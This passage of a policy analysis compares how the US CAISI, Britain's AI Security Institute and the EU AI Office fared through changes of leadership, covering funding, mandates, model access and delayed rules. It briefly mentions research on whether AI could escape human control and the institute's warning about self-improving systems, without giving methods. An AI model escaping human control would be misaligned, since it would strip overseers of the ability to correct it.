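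Washington is still interested in AI risk. Forcing a company to withdraw a model is a far heavier intervention than anything in Biden's order. But outsiders can now check less of the policy. The White House met its deadline for a voluntary testing framework, though by early August it had not disclosed what the framework contained or when companies would start to use it, according to MeriTalk's *Senate Democrats Seek Answers on White House AI Model Oversight*. That month, five Democratic senators wrote to the administration to complain of its "ad hoc and unpredictable approach" to restricting models and to ask for a statute.

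### The framework career staff wrote

NIST's AI Risk Management Framework went through less upheaval. Congress ordered it by law in January 2021, in the last weeks of Trump's first term. NIST's career staff wrote it over about 18 months of public drafts and workshops and published it in January 2023. It is a voluntary guide that sorts an organisation's work on AI risk into four functions. "Govern" covers who is responsible for what, "map" means identifying where a system will be used and whom it could hurt, "measure" means testing for those harms, and "manage" means deciding what to do about them. A July 2024 supplement applies the framework to generative AI and includes the risk that a model helps someone make a chemical or biological weapon.

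The AI Action Plan recommended that NIST remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion from its AI Risk Management Framework. NIST does not appear to have published a revised version. In April 2026, Americans for Responsible Innovation and more than 20 other groups, including the Software & Information Industry Association, still cited the framework's wide adoption when they asked Congress for more funding in their *House Letter FY27 NIST CAISI Funding* (2026).

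Several things probably protected NIST's AI Risk Management Framework from the change of government. Congress had asked for it, so a president could not simply revoke it, and companies had built it into their procedures. A Texas law that took effect in January 2026 also gives some protection in court to companies that follow the framework's generative AI supplement. But the law refers to the most recent version, so if NIST rewrites the supplement, Texas courts will use the new one.

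Companies can also ignore the framework without breaking any federal rule, so opponents of regulation had little reason to attack more than a few words in it. For the most dangerous models, a voluntary guide that lets each organisation decide how much risk to accept is a weak safeguard, and its survival matters less than the loss of the reporting duty.

### AISI under Sunak, Starmer and Burnham

Britain's AI institute grew out of a 2023 Downing Street meeting between Rishi Sunak, the Conservative prime minister, and the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Sunak recalled that the pace of development surprised even the executives, according to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026). He announced the institute at the Bletchley Park summit that November. Parliament has never passed a law about it, so a minister could close it without legislation.

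Labour kept the AI Safety Institute after winning the July 2024 election. In February 2025 Peter Kyle, the technology secretary, renamed it the AI Security Institute. It would no longer deal with bias or freedom of speech, and it gained a team to study criminal uses of AI with the Home Office, the interior ministry. In DSIT's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, Kyle insisted that the institute's work "won't change". In *Remarks made by Technology Secretary Peter Kyle at the Munich Security Conference*, he said that its staff were scientists and should not decide what counted as discrimination.

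His claim holds up fairly well. The institute kept its research on chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, and whether AI could escape human control. Kyle told Parliament in *Letter AI Security Institute* that the danger might come "from the models themselves" as well as from people who misuse them. But the change did affect researchers who study discrimination by algorithms, because they lost an institution that might have taken up their subject.

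The British renaming came four months before the American one. Both governments took "safety" out of the title, moved towards national security and dropped the social harms. The narrower mandate is harder to explain by party, since one government was centre-left and the other was led by Trump. A worry that "safety" had come to sound like censorship, or like hostility to industry, would account for both changes.

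AISI got £240 million in 2025 and spends about £66 million a year, according to Mint. AFP's *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* reports that in October 2026 the government promised another £120 million, along with £100 million for a separate laboratory to detect biological threats. At AISI's current rate of spending, the £120 million would last nearly two years.

Andy Burnham took over from Keir Starmer in July 2026. A few days later, Cavanaugh and Singer (2026) wrote that he would have to balance domestic priorities against a harsher geopolitical climate. Burnham raised AI's rank in government by giving Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, a seat at the Cabinet table, according to LBC's *PM acknowledges AI ‘risks’*. On 29 November AISI's two directors wrote to Burnham. The next day he quoted their letter to a committee of MPs and had the institute publish it as de Zoete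 and Burnikell (2026), *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*.

The letter told Burnham that AI companies were using AI to build their next models, and that systems able to improve themselves without people had become a much closer prospect in recent months. It warned that there was "no reliable evidence" that current safety techniques would be adequate for substantially more capable systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*. The directors described themselves as highly uncertain. Burnham responded by setting up a Cabinet committee on AI, which he will chair. He also promised to seek an international agreement while Britain leads the G20 group of large economies in 2027, and gave AISI the job of drafting standards for it, according to 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in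 the sand*.

One of the two directors, Henry de Zoete, had advised Sunak, a Conservative, on AI when the government was planning the Bletchley summit, and he then did a similar job for a Labour prime minister. In the United States, Collin Burns's time at CAISI ended after four days, apparently just because of which AI company he had worked for.

AISI is less independent than this episode suggests. Burnham chose to publish the letter, and a prime minister who disliked its message could have withheld it. Parliament has had some trouble reaching the institute directly. MPs asked for a meeting in July and heard nothing definite until September (Business and Trade Committee, 2026).

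AISI's access to models is also fragile, because the companies are American. A minister told the Lords on 16 June 2026 that AISI was among the few organisations that tried Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models before release. The Trump administration then made Anthropic cut off all foreign nationals. In September the Financial Times reported that Anthropic had withheld its latest model from AISI, although the institute had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before release only a week earlier. Infosecurity Magazine blames the gap on the Trump administration, which it says had blocked testing bodies outside the United States. On 12 October Narayan announced that AISI had resumed testing, with Google's Gemini 4 Argon among the models. It's not clear how much of the interruption was due to Washington's order and how much to the companies' caution. Either way, a change in American policy interrupted a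 British institute's work, and no British employment rule or statute could have prevented it.

Labour has also not kept its 2024 manifesto promise of binding rules for the few companies that build the most powerful models. LabourList's *AI superintelligence regulation is what we owe voters of this generation* (2025) criticised the government for not having introduced a bill by December 2025, and Ritchie was still asking for one in August 2026 in *Burnham should regulate AI at the model level*. Burnham's ministers plan to amend a cybersecurity bill so that companies have to report serious AI incidents, a much smaller measure than the manifesto promised. AISI has no more legal power over AI companies than it had under Sunak.

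### The EU's new dates

The EU's AI Act was already law when a new Commission took office in December 2024 under the same president, Ursula von der Leyen. The new Commission cared more about competitiveness than the old one had. In February 2025 it announced that it would withdraw a proposed directive on liability for harm caused by AI, which it could do by its own decision. Changing the AI Act required new legislation, which the Commission proposed in November 2025 in a package known as the Digital Omnibus.

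The most important delay concerns "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants or decides who gets credit. Their makers must assess risks, keep records and ensure human oversight. These duties were due to apply to standalone systems in August 2026 and to AI built into regulated products, such as medical devices, in August 2027. The European Parliament and the national governments reached a political agreement on the changes on 7 May 2026, according to the European Commission's *European AI Office*. Politis reports that the new dates are 2 December 2027 for standalone systems, a 16-month delay, and 2 August 2028 for products, a 12-month delay.

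The timetable did not change for the duties that matter most for catastrophic risk. Developers of general-purpose models have had to comply with them since August 2025, and the AI Office gained the power to enforce them on 2 August 2026. For the most capable models, the duties include dealing with the risks of weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. The Office can demand information, evaluate a model itself, and fine a company up to €15 million or 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover. The Omnibus package also added a ban, from December 2026, on systems that generate sexual images of children or of people without their consent.

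Whether delaying the high-risk rules weakened the Act depends on why legislators agreed to the delay. The Commission said that the technical standards companies needed to comply were not ready, which was true. But American pressure and industry lobbying also favored a delay. Kratsios told Congress in January 2026 that the administration was working to protect American companies from "stifling" foreign rules (Lima-Strong 2026, *Transcript*). The public record doesn't show whether the late standards were the reason for the delay or an excuse for it.

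### The three bodies side by side

| | CAISI | AISI | AI Office |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change of leadership | Biden to Trump, January 2025 | Sunak to Starmer, July 2024; Starmer to Burnham, July 2026 | New Commission, December 2024, same president |
| Legal basis | Commerce Department decision; a bill is pending | Government decision | Commission decision, with powers from the AI Act |
| Mandate | Narrowed to national security; now also opposes foreign regulation | Narrowed to security; still covers loss of control | Powers over general-purpose models arrived on time; other parts of the Act delayed |
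| Money | $10 million a year, unchanged | £100 million at first, £240 million in 2025, £120 million more in 2026 | €46.5 million at the start |
| Staff | Kept its technical core but went through three directors | Grew to about 250 | More than 125 on the Commission's website; more than 140 by its commissioner's count in 2026 |
| Published work | Model assessments halted in June 2026, then resumed for Chinese models | Continued, including a public warning to the prime minister | Codes of practice and guidance under the Act |

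Published safety reports also give a rough measure of what each testing body achieves. According to Transformer, OpenAI's report on GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's on Mythos and Fable list several weaknesses that AISI found and none from CAISI. The comparison is uneven because AISI has more than three times CAISI's staff, and CAISI may also have reported weaknesses privately.

### Staff, statute, party or leader?

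The way the three bodies employ people explains little of this. AISI relied on two-year appointments for many senior posts, and it grew. CAISI had a similar mix of new and fixed-term staff, and political leaders sidelined it without needing to dismiss its technical staff. Career staff seem to have kept the slow work going. The chemistry test and the November guidance appeared during months when CAISI had no permanent director, and drafting such documents takes people who stay in their jobs. But the decision to publish the most important findings did not belong to career officials.

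The effect of a statute is easier to see within one country than across three, because the leader stays the same. Trump revoked Biden's order in a day. His officials changed CAISI, which had no statute, by announcement and instruction, while the framework that Congress had asked for is still in place. In Brussels, the same Commission dropped an unpassed proposal on its own authority, but needed about six months and the consent of two other institutions to change some dates in a law. A statute seems to make change slower and more visible, but it doesn't prevent it. As in the EU, legislators can postpone a duty before anyone has had to comply with it.

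Even this comparison is imperfect, because Biden's order put duties on companies and the framework puts none on anybody. The framework might therefore have survived without Congress. The Act's rules for general-purpose models and for high-risk systems have the same legal force, but only one set kept its dates.

Agreement between parties looks like the best explanation for AISI's survival, but similar agreement has not fully protected CAISI. Conservatives founded AISI, Labour enlarged it, and no major party has campaigned to close it. CAISI also has support from both parties, at least in Congress, where Budd and Khanna sent fairly similar letters from opposite sides. That support preserved its $10 million in funding, but a handful of White House officials still halted its reports, because Congress had not instructed them otherwise.

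The remaining cause is the leader's preference. Sunak, Starmer and Burnham all wanted AISI, and Burnham seems to want it most. Trump wanted fewer rules in 2025 and tighter control in 2026, and CAISI's position changed both times. But a leader's preference is partly a result of the other causes. Closing AISI would have drawn criticism from a British prime minister's own side and from the opposition, and he may never have considered it for that reason.

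Three cases are too few to separate four possible causes, and the cases differ in other ways. The AI companies are in the United States, so an American testing body interferes with far larger commercial and military interests than a British one does. AISI has never faced a prime minister who disliked it. The EU's 2024 transition is a weak test because the Commission kept the same president. The most useful evidence should come in 2029, when a new American president takes office, Britain must hold an election by the summer, and a new Commission is due at the end of the year. If Congress has written CAISI into law by then, comparing its treatment in 2029 with its treatment in 2025 would probably be as close to an experiment as this subject allows.

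### When voters want something else

Policy continuity, meaning that a body's mandate, staff, money and published work survive a change of leadership, can preserve bad policy as well as good. If the EU had kept to its original date, it would have enforced duties on hiring software before companies had any agreed way to meet them. A framework written mainly in 2022 may be a poor guide to AI agents that work for days without supervision, so its survival could be a reason to worry.

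Elections are also supposed to change policy. Trump campaigned in 2024 on repealing Biden's executive order on AI, and he repealed it after he won. People who think the order was wise can regret the repeal, but they can hardly call it illegitimate. If career officials had found a way to keep the order's reporting requirement in force, they would have been overriding the result of an election.

The objection is weaker against what happened later. No party had asked voters whether CAISI should stop publishing its assessments, and polls suggest that opinion was moving towards more regulation. In a Quinnipiac University poll cited in the Hindustan Times report on the September order, 71 per cent of respondents preferred stricter limits on AI. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports an NBC exit poll from the November 2026 midterm elections, which gave Democrats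 both houses of Congress. More than half of voters said AI and data centres had weighed heavily in their choice of candidate. That doesn't show which policy they wanted, since many were probably thinking of their electricity bills.

A newly elected government is entitled to accept more or less risk from AI and to rewrite an agency's instructions to match. It has a much weaker claim to keep the public from learning how large the risk is, because voters need that information to judge the decision. The exception is detail that would help an attacker, which the classified process set up in June is meant to handle. CAISI could withhold that detail and still publish how capable a model is and how well its safeguards held, as it did for GLM-5.2.
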